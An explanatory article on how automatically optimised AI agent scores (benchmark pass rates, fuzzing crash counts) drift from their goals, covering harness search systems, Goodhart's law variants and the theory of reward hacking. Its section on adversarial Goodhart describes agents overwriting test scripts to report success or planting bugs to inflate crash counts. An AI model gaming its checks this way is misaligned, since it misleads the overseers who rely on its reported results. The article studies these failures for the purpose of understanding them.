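# How optimised agent scores drift from their goals: test pass rates and crash counts

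## What is an automatically optimised agent score?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in steps. It issues a command through a tool such as a command line, reads the result, and picks the next command, until it declares the task finished. An agent score is a single number that measures how well an agent does over many tasks. A common one is the pass rate, the share of tasks on which an automatic check accepts the agent's result. Another, used in the search for security flaws, is the number of distinct crashes the agent triggers in a target program.

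Engineers used to raise agent scores by hand, adjusting prompts and tools between test runs. Programs now do much of that work. They change the agent, run it, read the score and use the results to choose the next change. A score raised this way is automatically optimised. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) describe this kind of search in *Meta-Harness*. They think it became practical only around early 2026, once coding agents were good enough to make the changes themselves.

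### Agent, harness and verifier

An invented task illustrates most of the terms. An agent receives a folder containing a Python package whose date parser rejects 29 February, along with an instruction to fix the parser. The agent lists the files, opens the parser, edits a line, tests one or two dates and reports that the task is done.

The model only produces text. The code around it, called the agent harness, sets its prompts, tools, memory, roles and retries. Here the harness sends the model the instruction, passes its commands to a shell, returns the shell's output and closes the session at the end. Another harness might shorten long outputs or make the model go through a checklist before finishing. In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* (2026), an automatic search produced a harness that detects any submission without source-code changes and sends the agent a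 message that an empty submission cannot fix anything.

Differences of this sort move scores a great deal. Lee and colleagues collected leaderboard figures for nine agents built on the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, and the pass rates run from 58.0% to 81.8%. (They could not reproduce the top figure from the published code.)

The verifier is the program that determines whether an attempt counts as a success. In the example, it checks that the repaired parser gives a date for 29 February 2024 and an error for 29 February 2023. An agent that could read these two tests could write code that handles only those two dates, so benchmark designers usually use hidden tests, which the agent can't access while it works.

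Terminal-Bench 2, a public benchmark of command-line work, follows this pattern on a larger scale, with 89 tasks. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) explains that each task has four parts: a written instruction, a container (an isolated copy of a computer system with the needed files), a test suite, and a reference solution that shows one valid way to do the job. The tasks fall into 16 categories and three levels of difficulty. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists a sample that includes "cobol-modernization" (easy, software engineering), "raman-fitting" (medium, scientific computing), and "write-compressor" (hard).

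According to *Occamy-1.0* (2026), which used the 2.1 update of the benchmark, the agent works through shell commands until it considers the task complete, and the verifier then runs its test scripts in the same container that the agent has been changing. A task counts as solved only if every test passes, so an agent that passes nine tests out of ten gets no credit for that task. The pass rate is the number of tasks solved divided by the number attempted, so each of the 89 tasks is worth about 1.1 percentage points.

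Bug-finding needs another kind of check, because developers can't write a test for a flaw that nobody has found. The usual substitute is a sanitizer, a tool that developers build into a program to stop it and print a report when it makes certain errors. Suppose a C program sets aside 16 bytes for a name and then copies in 20. An ordinary build may overwrite four bytes of neighbouring memory and carry on. With AddressSanitizer built in, the program halts at the bad write and prints the type of error and the chain of function calls that led to it. *libFuzzer Integration Reference*, part of the documentation for Chromium, the open-source base of Google Chrome, lists sanitizers for other errors: MemorySanitizer for reads of uninitialised memory and the Undefined Behavior Sanitizer for faults such as integer overflow.

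A sanitizer build is made for testing and behaves differently from the program that people use. *ExploitGym* (2026) tested whether agents could turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. Many of its targets came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for testing open-source software with automatically generated inputs, whose sanitizer builds abort at the first memory violation. An attack cannot continue once the program has stopped, so *ExploitGym* rebuilt every target with the sanitizers turned off.

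### Who can read the hidden tests

An optimised score involves three components. The agent does the task, and the verifier evaluates the result. The optimiser changes the agent to raise the score, either by rewriting the harness around a fixed model or by training the model's weights.

The agent can't see the hidden tests, but the optimiser needs their results to have a score to raise, and it can learn much of what the tests contain along with those results. Suppose the suite in the date example also checks 29 February 1900, which never existed because a century year is a leap year only when it is divisible by 400. The agent's repair accepts the date, and the test fails after the agent's session has ended. The optimiser reads the result, perhaps with an error message, and adds a line to the prompt in the harness telling the agent to check the century rule when it works on dates. On the next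 run the agent passes without ever having opened the test file, because its instructions now include a fact from that file.

This is legitimate. The century rule is correct, and a human engineer with the same log might well add the same line. But it changes the meaning of "hidden", which now applies only to a single attempt and not to the search as a whole.

Designs differ in how much information about the results they give the optimiser. Some give it only the pass rate over all tasks. Others give it a verdict for each task, and some also include the output of the tests or of the program under test. The optimiser's prompt in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* also includes diagnostics that the system computes from the reference fix, the known correct solution. One compares the source files that the reference fix required with the files that the agent touched. Another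 compares the type of change in the reference fix (a new import, a guard, error handling) with what the agent produced. The agent doesn't see these diagnostics during a task, but the optimiser that writes the code steering it does.

Even if each run returned only a verdict, a search that tried 60 harnesses once on each of 89 tasks would send 5,340 verdicts back to the optimiser.

### The search loop

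Lee and colleagues write the aim of the search as a formula, which in shortened form is:

$$H^* = \arg\max_{H}\ \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(\tau, x)\,]$$

Here H is a harness around a fixed language model, and x is a task from the whole range that the agent should handle. Running the model inside the harness on a task produces τ, a record of the attempt that includes its prompts, commands and outputs. The function r turns that record into a reward, which is 1 or 0 on a benchmark with a plain pass or fail. 𝔼 is the average over both tasks and the model's randomness, since a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The objective is to find, among all possible harnesses, the one that gives this model the highest average reward. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) uses the same objective.

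No program can compute that average exactly, because it would have to attempt every task in the range infinitely many times. The optimiser instead estimates it by running a harness on a finite list of tasks, called the search set, and uses the mean reward as the score.

In Meta-Harness the search begins with a few existing harnesses, which the system runs and scores. It then goes round a loop:

1. **Propose.** A coding agent, the proposer, reads the files from earlier rounds and writes one or more new harnesses. Each is a single Python program.
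2. **Run.** The system checks that each new harness has the required interface, discards those that do not, and sets the fixed model to work on the search set inside the rest.
3. **Score.** The verifier judges the attempts, and the system works out the score.
4. **Diagnose.** The system files the harness's code, its scores and its execution traces in a new directory. The proposer looks through the directories for the causes of failure.
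5. **Repeat**, for a fixed number of rounds.

A typical run evaluates roughly 60 harnesses over 20 rounds and takes a few hours. The system then returns every harness that no other candidate beats on all measures. If the pass rate is the only measure, it returns the top scorer. If prompt length also counts, it can return several harnesses, some with shorter prompts and others with higher pass rates.

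Meta-Harness lets its proposer read much more than most earlier optimisers did. The proposer has the source code, scores and execution traces of all earlier candidates, including failures, and searches them with ordinary command-line tools because they are too long for one prompt. A single evaluation can generate up to 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this material, while the earlier methods that Lee and colleagues compared used at most about 30,000 per step. During the search on Terminal-Bench 2, the proposer opened a median of 82 files per round. About 40% of these were traces, a similar share was code, and only 6% were score summaries.

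The traces matter more than the scores. Lee and colleagues ran their search on text classification under three conditions. With scores and code alone, the median candidate harness reached 34.6% accuracy and the best reached 41.3%. Adding summaries written by a language model left the median about the same, at 34.9%, and the best candidate fell to 38.7%. With the raw traces, the median rose to 50.0% and the best to 56.7%. This is good evidence that an optimiser gains from knowing why an attempt failed, at least on that task. Designers who want a strong search therefore have a reason to give the optimiser more detail from the test runs.

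The log of the Terminal-Bench 2 search shows how the proposer uses all this. Its first two candidates each combined a plausible bug fix with a new prompt that told the agent to clean up after itself. They scored 5.6 and 6.7 points below the starting harness. In the third round, the proposer noted that both candidates used the new prompt, and concluded that the cleanup instructions were leading the agent to delete files the task needed. It kept the fixes and went back to the old prompt, which brought the score to within 1.1 points of the starting harness. Three more attempts to improve the agent's control flow also failed. In the seventh round, the proposer left the existing code alone and added a shell command that runs before the agent's first turn. The command lists the contents of the working directory, the installed programming languages, the package managers and the available memory,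 and the list is added to the prompt. This candidate scored highest in the run.

The change takes about 80 lines and is not specific to any task. It saves the agent the two to four turns it would otherwise spend finding out what the container holds. In the final evaluation with Claude Opus 4.6, the harness scored 76.4%, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, the hand-built harness it extends. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, it scored 37.6%, compared with 33.7% for Terminus-KIRA.

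That evaluation used the same 89 tasks as the search. In their other two experiments, on text classification and olympiad mathematics, Lee and colleagues used a held-out set of tasks, kept out of the search and used only for the final measurement, but they did not do this on Terminal-Bench 2. They explain that the benchmark is small and expensive, that splitting it would weaken the signal to the optimiser, and that repeated tuning on it is already standard practice. As a safeguard, they read the winning harnesses and ran automatic text searches for strings from particular tasks. Such a check would catch a harness with an answer written into it, but not a general-looking change that happens to suit these 89 tasks better than others. *SoL-Pi* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues, who found only limited gains on held-out tasks for the search methods they evaluated.

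The tasks can be split, though. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) reports a search on the same benchmark that used 36 tasks for development and kept 53 for the final test, with difficulty levels balanced between the two. Splitting the tasks makes the development score coarser, since each development task is then worth 2.8 points.

Other systems keep the loop and vary its parts. *HarnessFlow* (2026) surveys several of them. Some change only the wording of prompts, HARBOR searches over configuration settings, and SICA edits its own implementation. HarnessFlow itself uses a tree search, like those in game-playing programs, to choose which earlier harness to build on next.

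### One optimiser, two scores

AgentFlow is a useful case because it applies the same loop to both kinds of score. Hanzhi Liu, Chaofan Shou and colleagues, most of them at UC Santa Barbara, UC San Diego and the security company Fuzzland, published it in April 2026 as *Synthesizing Multi-Agent Harnesses for Vulnerability Discovery*. *Daily Scholar Papers Report* (2026), a digest of new research, summarises the method in some detail.

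An AgentFlow harness is a team of agents represented as a graph. Each node is an agent with a role, a prompt and a set of tools, and the edges show where each agent's output goes and which agent retries after a failure. In one step the optimiser can add an agent, rewire the graph, rewrite a prompt or remove a tool. Before spending money on a run, the system checks that the graph makes sense, for instance that every output mentioned in a prompt comes from an agent in the graph. This check rejects about a fifth of the proposals, which saves money but has no bearing on whether a high score is genuine.

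The loop has the same steps as before, with diagnosis as a separate call to a language model. *Automated Harness Synthesis* (2026) lists four kinds of feedback that reach it: test verdicts, the text that programs print, coverage (a record of which lines of the target's code ran) and sanitizer reports. From coverage, the optimiser can learn that its agents never reached the suspect code, which it could not learn from "no crash" alone. Agents inside the harness can receive the same feedback if their prompts contain the right placeholder. For Terminal-Bench 2, the digest does not specify whether "test output" in such a prompt means the hidden suite or tests that the agents run for themselves. If it meant the hidden suite, the agents would be less separated from the tests than the benchmark's design intends.

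Liu and colleagues used a different method to turn feedback into a score in each of the system's two uses. On Terminal-Bench 2, the score is the pass rate, which is the mean of the verifier's verdicts over the task set. On Chrome, it is the number of unique sanitizer crash signatures. A signature combines the type of error with the top functions on the call stack, so repeats of one crash count once. The goal behind the pass rate is an agent that completes the command-line work people give it, whether or not that work is in the benchmark. The goal behind the crash count is to find real vulnerabilities in Chrome so that its developers can fix them before attackers use them.

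On Terminal-Bench 2, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the fixed model, the pass rate rose from 35.2% to 84.3% during the search, or from about 31 solved tasks to 75. Aktagon's summary of the paper, also titled *Synthesizing Multi-Agent Harnesses for Vulnerability Discovery* (2026), divides the rise into phases. Repairs to tools and coordination added 28.8 points in the first five steps. Specialist agents and retry rules added 15.8 more by step nine, and running several agents in parallel and merging their results added the last 4.5 at step twelve. Liu and colleagues also repeated the search with parts of it switched off, and found that most of the gain depended on changes to prompts. Without those changes the search ended at 51.8%, compared with 71.9% without changes to tools and 76.4% without changes to the graph.

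The final score was 7.9 points above Meta-Harness's and led the public leaderboard at the time. It is also the last point on the search's own curve, so it was measured on tasks that guided the optimiser. The digest mentions no held-out tasks for AgentFlow and no warning that either score might be open to gaming. The limitations it lists are that one model proposes, runs and diagnoses the harnesses, that the graph cannot change while agents are working, and that the cost of the search per vulnerability is unclear.

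For the Chrome run, Liu and colleagues used a different model, Kimi K2.5, and a harness in which 192 agents explored a code base of more than 35 million lines in parallel. They found ten previously unknown vulnerabilities, and Google's reward programme for Chrome bugs accepted all of them. When the digest appeared, six had numbers in the public CVE vulnerability catalogue and four were still open reports.

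Liu and colleagues describe two of the ten as critical sandbox escapes, flaws that let an attacker break out of the restricted process in which Chrome handles web pages. Both are use-after-free errors, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. The official records only partly match this description. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-6297* (2026) gives Chrome's own rating of that flaw as Critical and mentions a potential sandbox escape, but GCVE's *CVE-2026-5280* (2026) gives Chrome's rating of the other as High and describes an attacker running code inside the sandbox. The order is reversed on CVSS, the general 0-to-10 scale for the severity of vulnerabilities. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-5280* shows a draft score of 9.6, which is critical, while INCIBE gives CVE-2026-6297 an 8.3, which is high.

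The optimiser raised a score that counted crash signatures, but the digest gives no total for those. It reports instead the ten vulnerabilities that Chrome's security staff accepted. The staff had no part in the search. On Terminal-Bench 2, by contrast, the verifier that guided the optimiser also produced the published result.

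## Why does a score come apart from its goal once it is optimised?

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers use it to control the economy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave this observation its familiar wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*).

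The optimiser of an agent score is in much the same position as those policymakers. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) treats the true quality of a result as a function that nobody can compute, and the evaluator's score as the proxy that the system optimises instead. Goodhart's law does not explain why the two diverge, by how much, or whether true quality gets worse or merely stops improving. The answers depend mostly on the kind of error the score makes in measuring the goal.

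### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often operate together.

Regressional Goodhart is the simplest kind. An imperfect proxy equals the goal plus error, so picking the candidates with the highest proxy values also selects for errors that raise the proxy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. A harness may have the best pass rate of its round because the model happened to pass three borderline tasks. One bug-finding harness may trigger more distinct crashes than an equally good one because its random inputs happened to reach a fragile parser early.

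Extremal Goodhart arises when optimisation moves candidates outside the range where people saw the proxy track the goal. The relationship may have been an approximation that becomes less accurate outside that range, or the process behind the data may change. Manheim and Garrabrant's example of such a change is wind speed, which relates to height differently below and above the atmospheric boundary layer. Between pass rates of 30% and 60%, the higher-scoring harness is probably more capable. Near the top, many unsolved tasks may have faulty tests, and a harness then gains points by matching the faults. With crash counts, the first ten signatures from a program may be ten different bugs, while the next two hundred are mostly the same bugs reached through other functions.

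In causal Goodhart, an intervention raises the score without advancing the goal, as when a teacher alters students' grades. Pass rates normally reflect skill because skill causes passes. But if the optimiser copies a fact from the hidden tests into the prompt, such as the century rule in the date example, the agent passes that task without getting better at other work. Crash counts normally reflect vulnerabilities because careless code causes both. But an optimiser can raise the count by having its agents call internal functions with arguments that the real program never uses, which produces more crashes without revealing any flaws an attacker could reach.

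In adversarial Goodhart, a second party has different aims from the people who set the score. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a possibly apocryphal story from colonial India in which British officials paid for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect the money. An agent trained to get its work accepted could overwrite the test script so that it always reports success. An agent rewarded for each crash could plant a memory error in the fuzz driver, the small program that feeds inputs to the code under test, and then trigger it.

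*Embedded Agency* rates the regressional form of Goodhart's law as the easiest to deal with, because Bayes' rule corrects for it. The extremal form involves a sharp change in behaviour and is harder to anticipate.

### How much of a high score is error

The correction for regressional error is short enough to derive. Let a harness's score U be the sum of its true quality V and an error E:

$$U = V + E$$

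Assume that V varies across candidates as a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ_V. Assume also that E is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ_E, and that it is independent of V. The best estimate of V given U is then a straight line through the mean, with a slope equal to the covariance of U and V divided by the variance of U. Because V and E are independent, the covariance is σ_V² and the variance is σ_V² + σ_E². Hence

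$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U=u] = \mu + \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_E^2}\,(u-\mu)$$

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove this formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and show that it holds approximately for errors that are not normally distributed but stay within a narrow range.

Suppose σ_V is 3 points and σ_E is 4 points. The fraction is then 9/25, or 0.36, so a candidate that scores 10 points above the mean is on average 3.6 points better, and the other 6.4 points are error. Its true quality varies around that estimate with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so there is about a 7% chance that it is worse than average. Picking the highest of many noisy scores makes a large error even more likely.

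Under these assumptions, every candidate's lead shrinks by the same fraction, so the top scorer is still the best choice, though its lead is overstated. The ranking can be wrong when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose one harness scores 10 points above the mean in a single run, and another averages 6 points above it over four runs. If averaging halves the error to 2 points, the second harness's expected lead is 9/13 of 6, or 4.2 points. The first harness's is only 3.6, so the second is the better choice despite its lower score. Repeated runs only reduce error that varies between runs, however, so they don't help when a task's test is wrong and produces the same error every time.

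Gao and colleagues point out that if this were the only mechanism, the goal would always rise with the proxy, but more slowly. A fall in the goal therefore needs another explanation.

### Rare, very large errors

The formula depends on very large errors being almost impossible, as they are under a normal distribution. Suppose the mean pass rate is 50% and the other numbers are unchanged, but one harness in a thousand contains a trick that makes the verifier accept every task. Those harnesses are of average quality.

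Among candidates that score at least 10 points above the mean, honest ones outnumber tricks by about 23 to one, and the group's true quality averages about 4.1 points above the mean. Only about three in ten million honest candidates score at least 25 points above the mean, so at that threshold tricks outnumber them by roughly 3,500 to one. The average true quality of this group is almost exactly that of a randomly chosen harness, so the stricter threshold loses nearly all of the 4.1-point gain.

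Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the value grows. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, the usual reason is that one of them is extreme. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove what this means for a proxy. They assume that V and E are independent, that V has a finite mean, that E is subexponential (slightly stronger than heavy-tailed), and that V's tail is sufficiently lighter than E's. Then, as the threshold t rises,

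$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U \ge t] \to \mathbb{E}[V]$$

In the limit, selecting for higher scores can leave the expected true value, V, no higher than it would be without selection. But if V has no upper limit, and the score's errors are independent of V with tails that thin out faster than any exponential, the expected value of V provably grows without bound as the selection threshold rises.

Heavy tails also defeat a common safeguard in training. Developers often penalise a language model for drifting from its starting point, and measure the drift by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same outputs. Suppose a model behaves as before almost all the time, but with probability c/t produces an output with a reward of at least t. These rare outputs add at least about c to the average reward, however large t is. Kwa and colleagues show that if rewards are heavy-tailed,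 the divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows. The average reward can therefore rise by any amount for almost no penalty, with no improvement in the work.

To check whether real scores have such errors, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, which are neural networks trained to predict human preferences. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 texts written by a chatbot, and the distribution of its rewards looked roughly normal. A direct search for texts with extreme rewards found only modest rewards. This is fair evidence that the rewards from those models have light tails, though the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts.

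A pass rate can't be strictly heavy-tailed, because it stops at 100%. Kwa and colleagues count a bounded score as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed curve fits it within its range. A trick that passes every task could produce that pattern. Heavy tails seem more plausible for a crash count, because it has no upper limit and one bug that yields hundreds of signatures is a large error.

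El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied independent errors that follow a power law, a common kind of heavy tail, with a goal that has a fixed maximum. As selection tightens, the goal first rises and then falls back to the average of all candidates. Among the top scorers the correlation between proxy and goal turns negative. They derive a rough rule for such errors: if the overall correlation is ρ, it can be counterproductive to keep a smaller fraction of candidates than

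$$\alpha = \sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$$

At a correlation of 0.9, this is about half the candidates, and at 0.99 it is 14%. By the same rule, a search that keeps the best of 60 harnesses would need a correlation of about 0.9999.

They also ran a toy simulation of 100,000 recommendation algorithms, using a measure that underestimated how strongly past recommendations shape a user's tastes. The measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The algorithm with the highest measured value achieved 986 on the goal, while the best available algorithm achieved 56,539. A fairly high correlation across all candidates is therefore weak evidence that the candidate a search selects will do well on the goal.

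### Which proxies are safe however hard the search

A designer might ask for a proxy that no optimiser could ever turn against the goal. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give this a precise meaning. They work with policies, which are rules for how likely an agent is to take each action in each state of its environment. A proxy and a goal are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, with

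$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{goal}}(\pi) > J_{\text{goal}}(\pi')$$

J is the average total reward that a policy earns. A proxy is unhackable if a policy with a higher proxy value is never worse for the goal.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" uses the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and is scored on the number of clean rooms. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, the score is an unhackable proxy, because any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the kitchen is worth 3, the robot can raise its score by cleaning the attic and bedroom instead, but this leaves the owner worse off because those two rooms are worth only 2.5 together. A pass rate likewise gives every task equal weight, whatever the solution is worth to the people who need it.

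Skalse and colleagues prove their main theorem for environments with finitely many states and actions and for rewards that depend only on the current step. The set of policies must contain an open set, meaning a region where all the action probabilities can vary a little in any direction. On such a set, a proxy and goal can be an unhackable pair only if one of them gives every policy the same value or if both rank all policies identically. The theorem applies to the set of all policies and also to the set of policies within a fixed margin of the best, so ruling out poor performers does not help.

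The reason is easiest to see for an agent that can pick one of two policies at random before it starts and stick to it. If the proxy and goal are unhackable, meaning they never rank two policies in opposite orders, some policy is best by both and some policy is worst by both. The agent can play the best one with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. Suppose another policy X matches the λ = 0.3 mixture on the goal and the λ = 0.7 mixture on the proxy. The λ = 0.5 mixture then scores higher than X on the goal but lower on the proxy, which an unhackable pair rules out. The two values of λ must therefore be equal for every X, so the proxy and goal rank all policies the same way. Skalse and colleagues reach the same conclusion by a different argument for policies that choose afresh at each step.

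For a finite set of policies, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the goal, as long as at least two of the policies behave differently. A search that compares 60 fixed harnesses chooses from a finite set, while training a model's weights changes its action probabilities continuously. The theorem guarantees only that such a proxy exists, and is no evidence that the pass rate on a particular benchmark is one.

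Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order, whether or not an optimiser would ever come across that pair, so a hackable proxy may never be hacked. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition that *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes as less strict. The proxy has to correlate with the goal under some base policy, and reward hacking occurs only when the optimised policy does worse on the goal than the base policy did. This definition also fits harness searches better, since a search has a starting harness to compare with. If a harness gains 10 points of score but only 3.6 points of quality over the starting harness, its score overstates the improvement, but this definition does not count that as reward hacking.

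### Effort moves to what the score covers

A score can change how an agent divides its effort, even without a trick or a lucky run. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which workers neglect tasks their employer cannot measure.

In the AI version, the quality of a result has N dimensions and the evaluation covers only K of them. The agent has a limited amount of effort to divide among the dimensions, and each extra unit of effort on a dimension yields less than the one before. The principal, meaning the person the agent works for, gives dimension i a weight w_i. The agent behaves as if the weights were

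$$\tilde w_i = \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i \quad\text{(measured)}, \qquad \tilde w_i = (1-\lambda)w_i \quad\text{(unmeasured)}$$

where r_i is the weight in the evaluation and λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. Unmeasured dimensions lose the largest share of their weight. Wang and Huang prove that these dimensions never get more effort than in the ideal division. They get strictly less whenever every dimension receives some effort in both cases. Total quality is always below the ideal.

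Suppose the two dimensions are passing the tests and keeping the code maintainable, and the principal gives each a weight of 1. Quality on each is the square root of the effort spent on it, and the evaluation covers only the tests, also with a weight of 1. The ideal division of effort is 50–50. When λ is 0.5, the agent spends 80% of its effort on the tests and 20% on maintainability, and total quality is 5% below the ideal. When λ is 0.9, the division is 99–1 and total quality is 23% below the ideal.

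The comparison is with an ideal division of the same effort, not with the agent before optimisation. An optimised agent can fall short of that ideal and still be much better than it was before. So the result supports the claim that some quality is lost relative to the ideal, but not the stronger claim that optimisation does harm.

For their second result, Wang and Huang assume that each tool adds a dimension of quality and that a fixed share of the pairs of tools each add another, because an agent can misuse one tool's output in the next. Going from ten tools to twenty raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of dimensions it covers falls towards zero.

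The fall in coverage alone doesn't support Wang and Huang's conclusion that reward hacking gets worse without limit as agents gain tools. The first result proves that there is a loss, not that the loss grows with the uncovered share, and many of the extra dimensions might matter very little. An end-to-end test also catches some misuse of tools indirectly, because the task fails. Wang and Huang correctly reply that a single score compresses all the dimensions into one number, but this is harmful only if the score weights the dimensions differently than the principal does.

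They add two conjectures, which they label as unproved. The first is that above some level of capability, an agent starts working to make its output harder to evaluate. The second is that around this threshold, a more capable agent may leave the principal worse off. Both require the extra assumption that evaluation covers less as agents become more capable, and the proofs are incomplete.

### The rise and fall of a reference reward

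Gao and colleagues made the best-known measurement of a goal that rises and then falls, using an earlier generation of models. They studied what happens when a reward model's score is heavily optimised. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at every step, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for people. This reference model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels.

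They then optimised a GPT-3 language model against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the model's weights to raise the proxy's score. Under both methods the proxy reward kept rising, while the reference reward rose, peaked and fell. They fitted the reference reward R with two curves:

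$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. For best-of-n sampling, the reference reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Optimising against larger proxies, or proxies trained on more data, reached a higher peak reference reward.

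The reference reward fell, so independent normal noise cannot be the whole explanation. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, because optimisation produced answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, length might indicate quality in ordinary answers but not in very long ones. Kwa and colleagues found light tails in the reward models they tested, so they suspect that the errors were not independent of quality.

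The experiment's results don't transfer directly to agent scores. Its reference was a model, so it didn't measure any gap between that model and what people want. Also, unlike a neural network, a test suite doesn't become unreliable merely because a program looks unfamiliar, although it checks only what its authors thought to check.

### When optimising a proxy does no harm

Selecting by a proxy score can still improve quality even when the score has become a poor measure of it. In the example with standard deviations of 3 and 4 points, score and quality have a correlation of 0.6 over all candidates. Within the top 1% of scorers the correlation is only 0.23, so the score is a poor guide to which of them is best. Yet their quality is on average 4.8 points above the mean for all candidates. As selection tightens, the correlation falls towards zero while quality keeps rising, a pattern that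 Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call benign in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. In their weak form of Goodhart's law, the goal stays below some level short of its maximum, and in their strong form it falls to its minimum.

Which of these happens depends on how quality and error are distributed:

| True quality | Error | Quality of the selected candidates as selection tightens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
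| Normal | Normal, independent | Rises without limit | Kwa and colleagues |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail, independent | Rises, and the proxy becomes nearly perfect | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Uniform, with a maximum | Exponential, independent | Rises, then levels off | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Uniform, with a maximum | Power law, independent | Rises, then falls back to the overall average | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
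| Exponential | Power law, larger where quality is lower | Falls to its minimum | Majka and El-Mhamdi |

The power-law case in which the error has the thinner tail may describe the early rounds of a harness search. In those rounds, repairing one broken tool can improve the results on dozens of tasks, while noise changes the score by only a few points.

Independence is sometimes unnecessary. For normal quality and error with covariance c, the slope of the shrinkage formula becomes

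$$\frac{\sigma_V^2 + c}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_E^2+2c}$$

Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the goal keeps rising with the score if quality varies more than error, whatever their covariance. In the example, quality varies less, so this isn't guaranteed. If c were −10, the slope would be −0.2, and a candidate scoring 10 points above the mean would be 2 points worse than average in quality. Crash counts could behave this way if agents that search patiently for one exploitable flaw add one crash signature each, while shallow agents collect dozens.

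The problem also disappears when an evaluation covers every dimension of quality, a case that Wang and Huang exclude from their result. They think such coverage is possible in formal verification, where a proof shows that a program meets its specification, but unrealistic for AI agents in general.

Even a proxy that fails under strong optimisation can be worth optimising up to a point, as the early rise in Gao and colleagues' reference reward shows. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent that pursues a fixed, outcome-based proxy brings about a catastrophe. Its examples of a proxy include the number of unit tests that a coding agent passes. The paper also proves that, under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces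 valuable results.

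## How much of a rise in pass rate is luck or fitting to the benchmark?

Even when no agent cheats and every test is sound, part of a rise in pass rate may come from luck and part from changes that help only on the tasks in the search set.

### The best of twenty equal harnesses

Suppose an agent works through 89 tasks, as on Terminal-Bench 2. It always solves 60 of them, never solves 10, and solves each of the other 19 half the time. On average it solves 69.5 tasks, a pass rate of 78.1%. All the variation between runs comes from the 19 uncertain tasks. If their results are independent, each adds a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the standard deviation of the number solved is

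$$\sqrt{19 \times 0.25} \approx 2.18 \text{ tasks} \approx 2.4 \text{ points}$$

Now suppose a search proposes 20 harnesses that are all exactly this good, runs each one once and keeps the top scorer. The highest of several independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, a known number of standard deviations above the mean. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives this number as 1.03 for four draws and 1.77 for sixteen, and for twenty it is about 1.87. The standard deviation here is about 2.4 points, so the winner's score is about 4.6 points too high on average. The search log then shows a rise from 78.1% to 82.7%, although the chosen harness is no better than the others. With 60 candidates, the number in a typical Meta-Harness run, the expected error is 5.7 points.

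In practice, candidates differ in quality, so picking the top scorer usually finds some real improvement too. If true quality also varies with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, the top scorer of 20 beats the average by about 6.5 points, and half of that lead is real. Running every candidate four times would cut the expected error among 20 equal candidates to 2.3 points.

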